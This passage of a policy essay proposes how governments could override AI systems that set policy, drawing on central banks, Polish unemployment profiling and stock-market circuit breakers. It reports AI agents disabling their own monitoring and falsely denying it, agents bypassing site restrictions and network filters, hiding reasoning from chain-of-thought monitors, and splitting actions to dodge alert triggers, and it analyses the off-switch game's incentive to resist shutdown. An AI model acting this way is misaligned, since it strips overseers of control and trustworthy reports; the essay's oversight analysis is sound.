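Polish job centres had a system somewhere in between. From 2014 to 2019, staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer, and the software gave each piece of information a score from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a review of internet policy and human rights. The final score put the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. A clerk could change the profile, but the rules made this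 difficult.

One practical way to tell whether a system decides or only advises is to ask what happens if no official acts. The motorway system decides, because its speed limit takes effect anyway, but the system in the Medicare trial only advises, because it can't refuse treatment without a clinician. By this test, the Polish software also decided, regardless of the clerks' formal powers.

The government needs a legal power to reverse the decisions of an AI system that sets policy itself. If the system only advises, officials can reject its advice, so an override power seems unnecessary provided that they sometimes do reject it.

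Most of these systems handle individual cases, but the rule that scores the cases is a policy. Poland's scoring rule determined which third of the country's unemployed people would find it hardest to get help. A government can therefore override either one result or the whole rule. A central bank sets one interest rate for everyone, so its override clause doesn't have to distinguish between the two.

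### Central banks as a model for AI

Nobody prominent seems to have proposed the central bank override as a model for controlling an AI system that makes policy. One of the nearest proposals came in 2023, when Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman called in *Foreign Affairs* for an international AI board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. They wanted experts to oversee the AI industry and did not discuss ministers overruling an AI system.

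BIS guidance covers how central banks should manage their own use of AI. *Building the bridge between authorities* (2026), from the central banking think tank OMFIF, proposes a "pre-committed, transparent and time-bound rulebook" for cooperation between central banks and finance ministries, both still run by people, and argues that AI makes it urgent.

An argument by Sir Paul Tucker, the former Deputy Governor, carries over better. He wrote in a Cato Institute essay that economics alone cannot settle the proper place of central banks in a constitutional democracy. By the same reasoning, forecasting unemployment better than any minister does not give an AI system the right to decide who should bear it.

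### What a central bank override takes for granted

An override power over a central bank works as intended only if five things are true:

1. The bank has something to lose from an override, so it takes the government's wishes into account beforehand.
2. The government can see what the bank decided and why.
3. People outside the bank could make the decision themselves.
4. The bank decides slowly enough for the override procedure to keep up.
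5. The bank obeys a lawful order.

Central banks have these features without anyone having to design them in, but in an AI policy system all of them depend on how developers build it and how officials use it.

### Something to lose

In Lohmann's model, the central bank compromises with the government because an override would produce more inflation than the bank wants. Many AI systems have no comparable reason to compromise. Suppose a system sets the housing subsidy in each city every month, and ministers overrule it for Leeds in March. In April it applies the same formula to Leeds and produces the same result, so ministers have to overrule it again. The power to override such a system corrects only the decisions that ministers inspect.

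One advantage of an AI system that never adjusts its decisions to suit ministers is that the number of overrides measures how often they object to those decisions. A central bank may have avoided being overridden because it accommodated ministers for years.

That changes if the developers retrain the system on its own record and count every reversal as an error. Suppose ministers reverse 200 of 10,000 subsidy decisions, all of them cuts in places where the governing party might lose its seats. The retrained system makes fewer cuts in such places, and ministers nearly stop overriding it, without anyone making a threat or any official deciding to favour those voters.

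This kind of accommodation could also go further than a central bank's. A central bank concedes just enough to avoid an override, because its officials still want low inflation. A system that has learned only to avoid reversals has no other goal to limit its concessions, so ministers who delegated the decision to get an independent judgement would instead get decisions that reflect their own preferences.

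### Seeing the decision and the reasons for it

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes its votes and its reasons, and MPs can question the Governor. The government may know less about the economy than the Bank does, but it can at least judge the Bank's reasoning.

An AI system's closest equivalent to minutes is its chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a problem. Developers use it to look for misbehaviour, and it is often informative, but it can leave out what mattered and there are signs that it is becoming less useful. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information when the model misbehaved. According to The Stack, a technology news site, it was often shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. OpenAI linked the change to the model's growing ability to do tasks without writing out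 the steps.

Training can make the problem worse. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. An agency that penalised its system for giving politically awkward reasons might similarly end up with fewer awkward reasons on file and no change in the decisions.

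When a minister is considering whether to override an AI system's decision, a wrong reason for that decision can be worse than no reason. Suppose a procurement system rejects a bid and records that the price was too high, when the deciding factor was the bidder's region. A minister who reads the file will probably let the decision stand. Central bank governors can also give misleading reasons, but a committee has nine members, some of whom vote against the majority and can explain why.

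### Taking the decision back

If the Treasury overrode the Bank of England, it would have to set one number, the interest rate, and it employs economists who could do so. Taking over from an AI system may need far more people. If a system decides 10,000 benefit claims a day and a trained caseworker needs 20 minutes for each, the government needs about 420 caseworkers working eight-hour days. An agency that adopted the system to save money will probably have let most of its caseworkers go, and those who remain will be out of practice.

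Staff must also be willing to disagree with the system, and in Poland they seldom were. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. They had little time, worried about their supervisors' reaction if they turned out to be wrong, and tended to assume the computer was objective. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, a study of the values and norms built into the scoring, calls the system "supposedly neutral".

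Despite the clerks' restraint, 44 per cent of local job centres in an official evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III, which reduced their chances of getting help. At Poland's Constitutional Court, the Human Rights Commissioner objected on more formal grounds, arguing that Parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the tool could use.

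Poland was not unusual. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies and compared the oversight they require with research on how people oversee algorithms in practice. The vast majority of that research suggested that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. Green also argues that these policies do harm, because they give agencies a false sense of security about adopting bad algorithms and let the sellers and buyers escape blame when the algorithms fail.

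Two newer experiments, both published in 2025, support this. In one, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow it as those advised by one designed to be fair. In the other, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job candidates. Participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the advice favoured one race, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time.

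There is also some good evidence that experienced staff can sometimes resist a system's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-welfare tool show wrong risk scores to the staff who decided which reports to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Unlike participants in a short online experiment, the staff had other information about the families and experience of judging it.

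All these studies are about people reviewing one case after another. A minister reconsidering a whole rule has more time, more advisers and a political motive to find fault, and so may be much more willing to override it. But ministers rely partly on frontline staff to tell them about problems. If clerks change fewer than one profile in a hundred, the system will appear to be right more than 99 per cent of the time in the figures that reach the minister.

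### Speed

The Monetary Policy Committee meets eight times a year, so it would normally hold at most one meeting in the 28 days allowed for Parliament to approve an order under section 19. An AI system that decides 10,000 benefit claims a day would decide 280,000 in that time.

An order to override an AI policy system could take effect at once, as one under section 19 can, but the system may do harm before anyone notices a fault. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an action may already be complete by the time monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo what the system has already done. There is also no general way to resume a conversation that the monitoring has stopped. A government that halts a payments system halfway through a run could therefore have to work out which half of the country has already been paid.

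An AI policy system's decisions are also harder to reverse than a central bank's. If a central bank raises its rate by a quarter of a point and the government cancels the rise a week later, most borrowers will hardly have noticed. If an AI system wrongly stops a family's housing benefit, the family may lose its home before anyone corrects the mistake, and each such family needs a separate remedy.

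Central banks can also move fast. In September 2022 the Bank of England started buying government bonds five days after a budget caused a crisis. But that was one large, public intervention that ministers knew about immediately. An AI system's most harmful decisions may be thousands of small ones that each look unremarkable.

### Obedience and the off-switch game

A central bank that refused to carry out a valid direction would be breaking the law, and a court could order it to comply. An AI system can't be held in contempt of court, so the court could instead give orders to the officials who run it, but those orders would work only if the officials were able to make the system comply.

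*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. In its model, a robot's only aim is to do what a human wants, but the robot is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose an AI system manages a reservoir during a drought and plans to cut the supply to farms. The plan is worth 10 points if it matches what people want and −8 if it doesn't, and switching the system off is worth 0. If the system estimates a 60 per cent chance of a match, going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 points on average. Waiting for a human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because a human who always judges correctly will allow the plan if it matches what people want and switch the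 system off if it doesn't.

The last column of the table assumes a human who makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the plan is good or bad.

| Chance that the plan is good | Go ahead | Switch off | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 95% | 9.1 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

At 60 per cent, waiting is the best option even with the fallible human. At 95 per cent, it is best only if the human is wrong less than about 4 per cent of the time. If the human is wrong more often than that, a system whose only goal is to give people what they want serves that goal better by not letting them stop it.

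Later papers have questioned how much the original result proves. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of belief and human error, and called the original's assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) rebuilt the model so that the robot learns about people's preferences from their behaviour. It still found that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain and knows the human is irrational. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that the incentive can also disappear if the programmers wrongly specify what the robot should learn.

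A more basic objection is that developers don't build current AI models this way. They train models on text and feedback, and nobody can identify the part of a model that represents its uncertainty about what people want. The game describes a design that might be worth aiming for, but we can't use it to predict what an existing system will do.

Governments gave up control of interest rates because they expected to misjudge them before elections. An AI policy system that took this history into account would treat a minister's order in an election year as probably mistaken, and in the off-switch game, that belief would give it a reason to resist. A central bank governor given the same order obeys because the law requires it, even if certain that the minister is wrong. An AI policy system would need to be just as obedient, even when it had good grounds for thinking the order was bad.

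### What developers reported in 2026

Developers' own reports from 2026 on how well AI systems keep to the limits people set are mixed. In October OpenAI described two agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that had weakened its internal safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one switched off automatic alerts to the security team, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to do so. The other removed a monitoring connection while moving a program, to match the example it was copying, then falsely told the user it had not.

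Both OpenAI agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no "satisfying explanation" yet. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company did not rate the incidents among its most severe.

Neither agent defied an order to stop. The incidents are still relevant to overrides because a direction has to be in words, and these agents read narrow instructions far too broadly. The false denial is more troubling, because a minister who has ordered a system to stop using a rule needs to know whether it has stopped, and asking the system may not be enough.

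The same month, Anthropic reported a different problem in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some cases, its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and stopped giving Claude live web access in internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Claude was trying to finish its task, and a system that treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task could treat a government's direction the same way.

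The behaviour was more frequent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The test involved hacking, with internet access and without the usual safeguards, so that rate doesn't indicate how often a benefits system would overstep.

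Google's results were better. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. Earlier in the year, *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs, often because they were overeager to reach a goal or play a role.

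The admissions by OpenAI and Anthropic are more convincing evidence, since neither company gained from publishing them. Google's result is encouraging, but a model may behave better if it can tell it is being tested. Together, the reports suggest that disobedience is uncommon and usually looks like excessive zeal. That failing would be tolerable in an office assistant, but if a system making thousands of decisions a day had it, ministers could not rely on an order alone to end a policy.

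### Where AI makes an override easier

#### No resignation

One of the main reasons governments hesitate to issue a direction to a central bank is that a governor who disagrees can resign and frighten investors. An AI system cannot resign or publicly criticise the decision, so ministers can overrule it and keep using it without facing that threat.

An AI system cannot resign in protest when ministers override it, as a central bank governor can. This is convenient for ministers but not always good for the public, because voters learn from a resignation that something serious has happened. If ministers can override decisions without political damage, they have little reason to accept any they dislike, and delegating those decisions achieves very little. Officials who run the system could still resign in protest, but few would have a governor's public standing.

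#### Full logs

Developers can search their AI systems' records on a large scale, whereas nobody can search everything that a central bank's staff said and thought before a decision. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other cases as serious.

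The logs helped only because somebody looked in the right place. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It is also uncomfortable that an AI model had to do most of the reading, but one person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need more than 700,000 hours.

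#### Rehearsal on copies

Officials can come very close to rerunning an AI system's past decisions under different instructions. A Chancellor can't rerun last year's Monetary Policy Committee meetings to see what the committee would have done under a different target. Before ordering the procurement system to ignore a bidder's region, officials could run a copy of it on last year's bids with and without the order and see which contracts go to different bidders. They could also change only the region in 1,000 rejected bids. If 150 of them now win, region affected the decisions, regardless of the reasons the system recorded at the time.

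Developers already test AI models in large simulations. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran it through a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Rehearsing an override on a copy of an AI system is useful only if the copy behaves as the real system will. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) tested four models for sabotage in a simulated AI company and examined whether models can tell such a simulation from real use. If a system can tell the difference, the copy might obey an order during the rehearsal that the original would disobey.

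A copy of the system also cannot show how people will respond to the order. Once bidders learn that region no longer counts, firms that didn't apply before will start to, and last year's bids include no data on them.

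## How to design an override for an AI policy system

Suppose an energy regulator puts an AI system in charge of electricity prices. Every hour the system sets a tariff for each of 12 regions, higher when power is scarce and lower when plentiful. It publishes each tariff half an hour before it takes effect. Ministers have set the goal of a reliable supply at the lowest cost to households, and the law lets the government override the system.

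Section 19 gives Britain's Parliament 28 days to approve an order. In that time, the hourly tariff system would make 672 decisions for each region. If the government had to wait for the vote, all of those tariffs would take effect before it could intervene. Letting it act at once would allow it to set them all itself before Parliament voted. The designers also have to provide what a central bank already has, such as staff who could make the decisions themselves.

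### 1. Separate the levels of intervention

A government that can only take over completely will hesitate to act on a mere suspicion. The tariff system's override therefore has four levels.

| Level | What happens | How long it lasts | Cost | Beats doing nothing if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The current tariff stays in place | Up to 2 hours | £2 million | 4% |
| Fallback | A published table sets the tariffs | 3 days, or until engineers fix the fault | £5 million | 10% |
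| Direction | The minister sets a particular tariff | Up to 3 days, renewable | £20 million | 40% |
| Suspension | The system loses its authority | Until Parliament restores it | £60 million | No single error is enough |

The worst mistake the system could make is to set a very low price at 6 p.m. Millions of cars and heaters would start drawing power at once, and part of a region would lose its supply. Suppose such an error costs £50 million and a pause costs £2 million. Pausing then costs less on average than doing nothing if the chance that the tariff is wrong is above 2/50, or 4 per cent.

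At a 5 per cent chance of error, 19 out of 20 pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. Together, the 20 pauses cost £40 million and prevent £50 million of damage, so they are worth it even though 19 of them may look like a waste.

A direction costs ten times as much as a pause, so its threshold is ten times as high. If Parliament added a vote that raised the cost to £30 million, the threshold would rise from 40 to 60 per cent. Even above that threshold, a cheaper level may work just as well. At 70 per cent, a pause could prevent the same blackout for £28 million less. The minister needs a direction only if neither a pause nor the fallback table will solve the problem. Suspension costs more than a single error would, even if that error were certain, so it makes sense only if the fault is likely to recur.

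A pause can be easy to order because it lasts two hours and doesn't let anyone choose the price. A lasting takeover should be deliberately harder, because it would let ministers hold tariffs down until an election. Companies that build power stations need decades to earn their money back, and if they expect this kind of interference they will build fewer or charge more. Lohmann's override cost is therefore useful at the higher levels, where designers should require publication and votes, but harmful at the lowest.

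The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill about large AI companies' models, also lists graded measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities and shutting it down. If officials have these options but only ever discuss the most drastic one, the milder ones are probably too hard to use.

### 2. Set the triggers

Stock exchanges have long used numerical triggers. In the United States, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. (The two shorter halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m.)

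In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7 per cent trigger halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Nobody had to decide whether the circumstances were extreme, and no politician had to take the blame. The halts gave traders time to think but did not stop prices from falling, and on 16 March the index ended the day down 12 per cent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, although the exchanges were judging their own rules.

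Badly chosen thresholds can do harm. In January 2016 China began pausing stock trading when the market fell 5 per cent and closing it for the day at 7 per cent. The thresholds were so close that investors rushed to sell after the first halt, before the market could close. The market closed early twice in four trading days, and the regulator dropped the scheme.

For the tariff system, an alert could go off when a new tariff is more than 50 per cent above or below the one in the fallback table, or when two independent measurements of supply disagree. It has to cover low tariffs as well as high ones, because households will complain about a high price but won't complain about a very low one until the power goes out.

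The designers also have to decide what happens if nobody responds to an alert. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August 2026, TechSpot reported, the company must pause an AI system's activity if staff cannot dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The tariff system needs a shorter limit, say ten minutes. If an official is busy or afraid to decide, the result is then a pause that costs £2 million instead of a blackout that costs £50 million.

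Numbers are less suitable for a direction or a suspension, which may depend on whether a tariff is fair to poorer regions. Both need a written finding that others can challenge. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after finding that an incident had already occurred, such as unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, or a model hiding its actions from monitoring. Waiting for such evidence is reasonable before closing down a company's main product, but not before pausing a price for two hours.

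If staff clear nearly every alert within seconds, the trigger is too sensitive and staff have stopped checking the alerts. If a blackout happens without an alert, the trigger is not sensitive enough or measures the wrong thing.

### 3. Decide who may act

One duty engineer should be able to order a pause without asking anybody. Fear of a supervisor's reaction helped keep Polish job-centre clerks from overruling their software, so the law should protect anyone who pauses the system in good faith. The regulator's head of operations can switch to the fallback table. Only the minister can issue a direction, and a suspension needs Parliament's approval. Restarting the system after a fault should take two engineers, because a mistaken restart can do far more harm than a mistaken pause.

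American politicians disagree about who should be able to shut down AI companies' models. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the Homeland Security secretary, while a rival Senate bill would leave it with the companies. In November, California's governor released recommendations that included letting state officials order an immediate shutdown, as the Lost Coast Outpost (2026) reported in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch*.

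A company knows its own model best but loses money when the model stops. The tariff system's supplier would have the same conflict of interest, so both the supplier and people who don't work for it should be able to pause the system.

A formal right to intervene may not be enough. OpenAI's board can overrule the company's management on safety decisions, and thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, asks how to ensure that board members feel able to use that power. At the energy regulator, the shift records would give some indication of whether engineers feel free to order a pause. If the same two engineers order every pause, the others probably don't.

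### 4. Keep a fallback that staff can run

An interest rate can stay unchanged for weeks without much harm, but an electricity tariff goes out of date within hours. A price of 8p a unit that made sense at 4 a.m. would be dangerous at 6 p.m., so a pause has to be short and something else has to set the price afterwards.

An override could restore an earlier version of the system, an option the AI Kill Switch Act mentions. The earlier version would be almost as efficient as the current one, but it may share the fault, especially if both rely on the same broken sensor. Staff could instead set prices themselves. Twelve regions need 288 tariffs a day, and at 15 minutes each, setting them would take nine people working eight hours a day.

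A published table with a price for each region, season and hour of the day is much cruder, but one clerk can run it and anyone can check the clerk's work. It is probably the best choice for the first few days, with staff adjusting prices by hand if the weather is unusual.

The table has to be kept up to date. As more people buy electric cars, demand moves to different hours and the old prices fit less well. If this raises the cost of using the fallback from £5 million to £15 million, the threshold for using it rises from 10 to 30 per cent. That would weaken the regulator's override without any change in the law. A growing gap between the table and the system's ordinary tariffs would be an early warning.

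The regulator may need the fallback even if it never uses its own override. If the tariff system runs on an American company's model, a shutdown order from Washington could stop it. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that members of the House of Lords asked for similar emergency powers in Britain in September 2026. British ministers are also seeking a power to make energy companies stop using a technology supplier that the ministers consider a security risk.

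### 5. Give the overrider independent information

At 5:30 p.m. on a January evening, the system publishes a tariff of 6p for the north, starting at 6 p.m. The fallback table gives 40p. The duty engineer has ten minutes to clear the alert, and needs to see both prices, the deadline and the latest measurements from instruments that the system doesn't control. The measurements show that the wind farms are producing almost nothing, although the system's tariff assumes strong wind.

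The system's explanation should come last on the screen, because it may leave out what mattered. If it comes first, the engineer may spend the ten minutes checking whether the argument makes sense instead of whether the wind is blowing.

The engineer also needs to estimate the chance of error. Nobody can tell 3 per cent from 5 per cent by instinct, but the engineer can work out an estimate from past alerts.

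| Type of alert | Past cases | Real errors | Error rate | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff far from the table, measurements agree | 300 | 6 | 2% | No |
| Measurements disagree, tariff close to the table | 200 | 14 | 7% | Yes |
| Both problems | 20 | 9 | 45% | Yes |

The January alert belongs in the last row, so the engineer should pause. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the true rate is very unlikely to be as low as 4 per cent. The regulator will have hardly any past cases in the system's first months, so it should pause more readily until it has some.

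Monitoring also costs money. TechSpot cited estimates that OpenAI's monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That expense is easy to justify for a system in which a single error can cost £50 million. If engineers copy the system's explanation into the log as their reason for clearing an alert, that would be a sign that the money is being wasted.

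### 6. Carry out the order without the system's help

An engineer who wants to pause the system should not have to ask it to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now halts its own research models. It uses a central system called Control Room, which works in three steps according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report:

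1. When the monitoring system detects a serious problem, it sends Control Room the identification number of the job to stop.
2. The job soon asks the company's servers to run the model again, as it must do to continue.
3. The servers check whether the job still has permission, find that it does not, and refuse.

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. The delay arises because the servers store permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request. The halt works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own programs, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers.

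An incident in September shows why this is needed. An AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. That was five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had announced in August. In that time, the tariff system would have set at least two more tariffs for every region.

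The tariff system could use a similar design. Household meters would accept a new tariff only if it came with a permit from the regulator's own server. The engineer would pause the system by stopping the permits. OpenAI can simply stop a research job, but an electricity meter always needs a price, so the meters would keep the current tariff for up to two hours and then switch to the fallback table stored in their memory. They would do the same if the permit server broke down.

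Some experts doubt that kill switches can work, because large models run across many data centres and a company may not control them all. This is a much smaller problem for a policy override, because the regulator can leave the model running as long as the tariffs it sets no longer have any effect.

The regulator also does not need a 35-second halt if it has half an hour's notice of each tariff, but it does need to act before the tariff starts. If a pause takes effect halfway through the hour and prevents only half the damage, the threshold doubles to 8 per cent. The regulator should therefore measure the time between the order and its effect in every test, and treat any increase as a fault.

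### 7. Publish the order

The regulator should enter every pause in a public log within an hour, with the region, the time and the type of alert. The log should not name the engineer, because fear of appearing in the news might make them hesitate. A direction calls for much more openness. The minister should publish the exact tariff and the reasons for it on the same day, along with any objection from the regulator. Everybody can see the price on their meter, so secrecy would mainly hide who chose it.

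If the regulator has paused the system because of a cyberattack, there is a case for delaying disclosure of the details, since they might help the attackers. The regulator could withhold them for a week but tell the chair of a parliamentary committee immediately, much as Britain's arrangements for secret bank rescues require.

The British proposal on risky technology suppliers would allow more secrecy. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers would have to announce that they had issued a direction and name the company that received it, but not the supplier concerned. They could also bar the company from discussing the direction. This secrecy may be sensible when ministers suspect foreign spying, but it isn't justified when a minister wants cheaper electricity before an election. The publicity rule has failed if journalists find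 an override that is missing from the public log.

### 8. Make the order expire

A 15-minute trading halt ends automatically, but the AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for a shutdown order. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force during the review, and the request fails if the Secretary has not answered within five days. The company can also go to court. These rules may be right for a model that has escaped its developers' control, but they could let a government takeover of an AI system that sets tariffs continue for months simply because nobody had acted to end it.

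A direction on tariffs could lapse after 72 hours unless a parliamentary committee renews it. The minister could then set at most 72 tariffs in each region before a vote, instead of 672. A committee of a dozen members could meet in time, though a whole chamber might not be able to.

When a direction lapses, the system should take over again, because the minister has failed to persuade the committee. After a technical fault, restarting the system just because three days had passed would be dangerous, so two engineers should first certify that the fault is gone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a comparable rule, under which the company would prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. If the engineers have not certified the repair within two weeks, Parliament should decide, so that officials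 who dislike the system cannot keep it switched off indefinitely.

The law must also stop anyone from stringing pauses together, which would let them take over for a long time while meeting only the requirements for a short pause. It could limit pauses to 12 hours per region in any 30 days. If a region keeps reaching the limit, its engineers are using pauses to avoid the harder decision about whether the system works there.

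### 9. Rehearse

OpenAI found out during a real incident that its automatic stop did not work. Two days earlier, California's governor had signed an order directing state officials to check regularly that any kill switch works. US exchanges regularly test their trading halts. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to be able to shut their models down, but does not require them to practise doing so.

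Suppose the tariff system makes two serious errors a year and an untested cut-off fails three times in ten. At £50 million each, the failures cost 2 × 0.3 × £50 million = £30 million a year. If monthly tests reduce the failure rate to one in ten, they save £20 million a year. A test at 3 a.m., when little can go wrong, might cost £200,000, or £2.4 million a year.

Once a year, staff should also run the tariffs from the table for a whole winter day, because a 3 a.m. test won't show whether they can cope with the evening peak. Staff can try out a direction on a copy of the system, but that won't show whether the night shift knows the password.

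If the regulator tests the override by pausing the tariff system every month, another pause will hardly be news and is unlikely to cause the sort of alarm that held Darling back in 2007. But the tests are probably too easy if they always succeed and the same well-prepared team always runs them.

### 10. Review the decisions that nobody stopped

After a trading halt in the United States, a working group of exchanges and trading firms has to report on how the halt went. The group also has to review any day on which the market falls by more than 5 per cent without a halt, such as 4 April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell by 6 per cent. Reviewing these days can show that a trigger is set too high, which nobody would learn from studying only the halts.

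Auditors of the tariff system should similarly examine every override, a sample of the alerts that engineers cleared, and a sample of tariffs that caused no alert. The 4 per cent threshold gives them two simple tests:

- If fewer than 4 per cent of pauses prevented a real error, engineers are pausing too readily.
- If more than 4 per cent of cleared alerts were real errors, engineers are pausing too rarely.

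Suppose engineers cleared 1,000 alerts last year without pausing the system, and 60 of them were real errors. Pausing for all 1,000 would have cost £2 billion, but the errors cost £3 billion. Nobody would have discovered this from the log of pauses, which might look sensible.

The auditors should not work for the regulator or the supplier, since a bad result would embarrass both. California is considering something similar for AI companies. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions a proposal to place independent third parties inside the companies to check their safety evaluations. Auditors who share an office with the people they assess may become too friendly with them, so replacing the auditors every few years would help.

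### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union already has a law on human oversight of AI. Article 14 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
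- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

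These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

The Act might not cover the tariff system. Its list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but a lawyer could argue that a price is not a safety component, even if a wrong price can cause a blackout. A government that wants these protections for every AI policy system would have to write them into its own law.

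Article 14 is a good basis for the lower levels of an override. Its "safe state" requirement is especially useful because it makes developers think about what happens after the system is stopped. Its provisions for human overseers are much weaker, since research on human oversight suggests that staff can understand automation bias and still follow a bad recommendation. Article 14 also doesn't cover when an elected government may impose its own policy, how long that policy lasts or whether Parliament votes on it.

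### Political abuse

An override that is easy to use may tempt ministers to use it to win votes. Suppose a minister wants cheaper electricity for the six weeks before an election. Pauses would be almost useless, because only engineers can order them, they don't let anyone choose a lower price, and the limit allows them for at most 24 of the 1,008 hours. The minister would need a direction and 13 renewals, each with a public vote.

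A government with a loyal majority on the committee could still win all 13 votes, so the law could also make the government pay for what it orders. If the direction cuts the price by 3p a unit and households use 100 million units a day, the Treasury would owe the electricity companies £3 million a day, or £126 million over the six weeks. Investors would then have less to fear from elections, and voters could ask whether the money was well spent.

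This won't stop a government that is willing to pay and to defend the policy in public, and perhaps it shouldn't. Elected politicians are entitled to choose cheaper electricity at the taxpayers' expense. The danger is greater if ministers can privately pressure the engineers, so the law should require the regulator to log any contact from a minister about a pause.

### Learning to avoid the trigger

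The other serious objection is that the system may learn which tariffs set off an alert and avoid them. This would be welcome if it stopped setting dangerously low evening tariffs because engineers kept pausing them. But it might learn to make the same cut in two smaller steps, an hour apart, so that neither sets off the alert.

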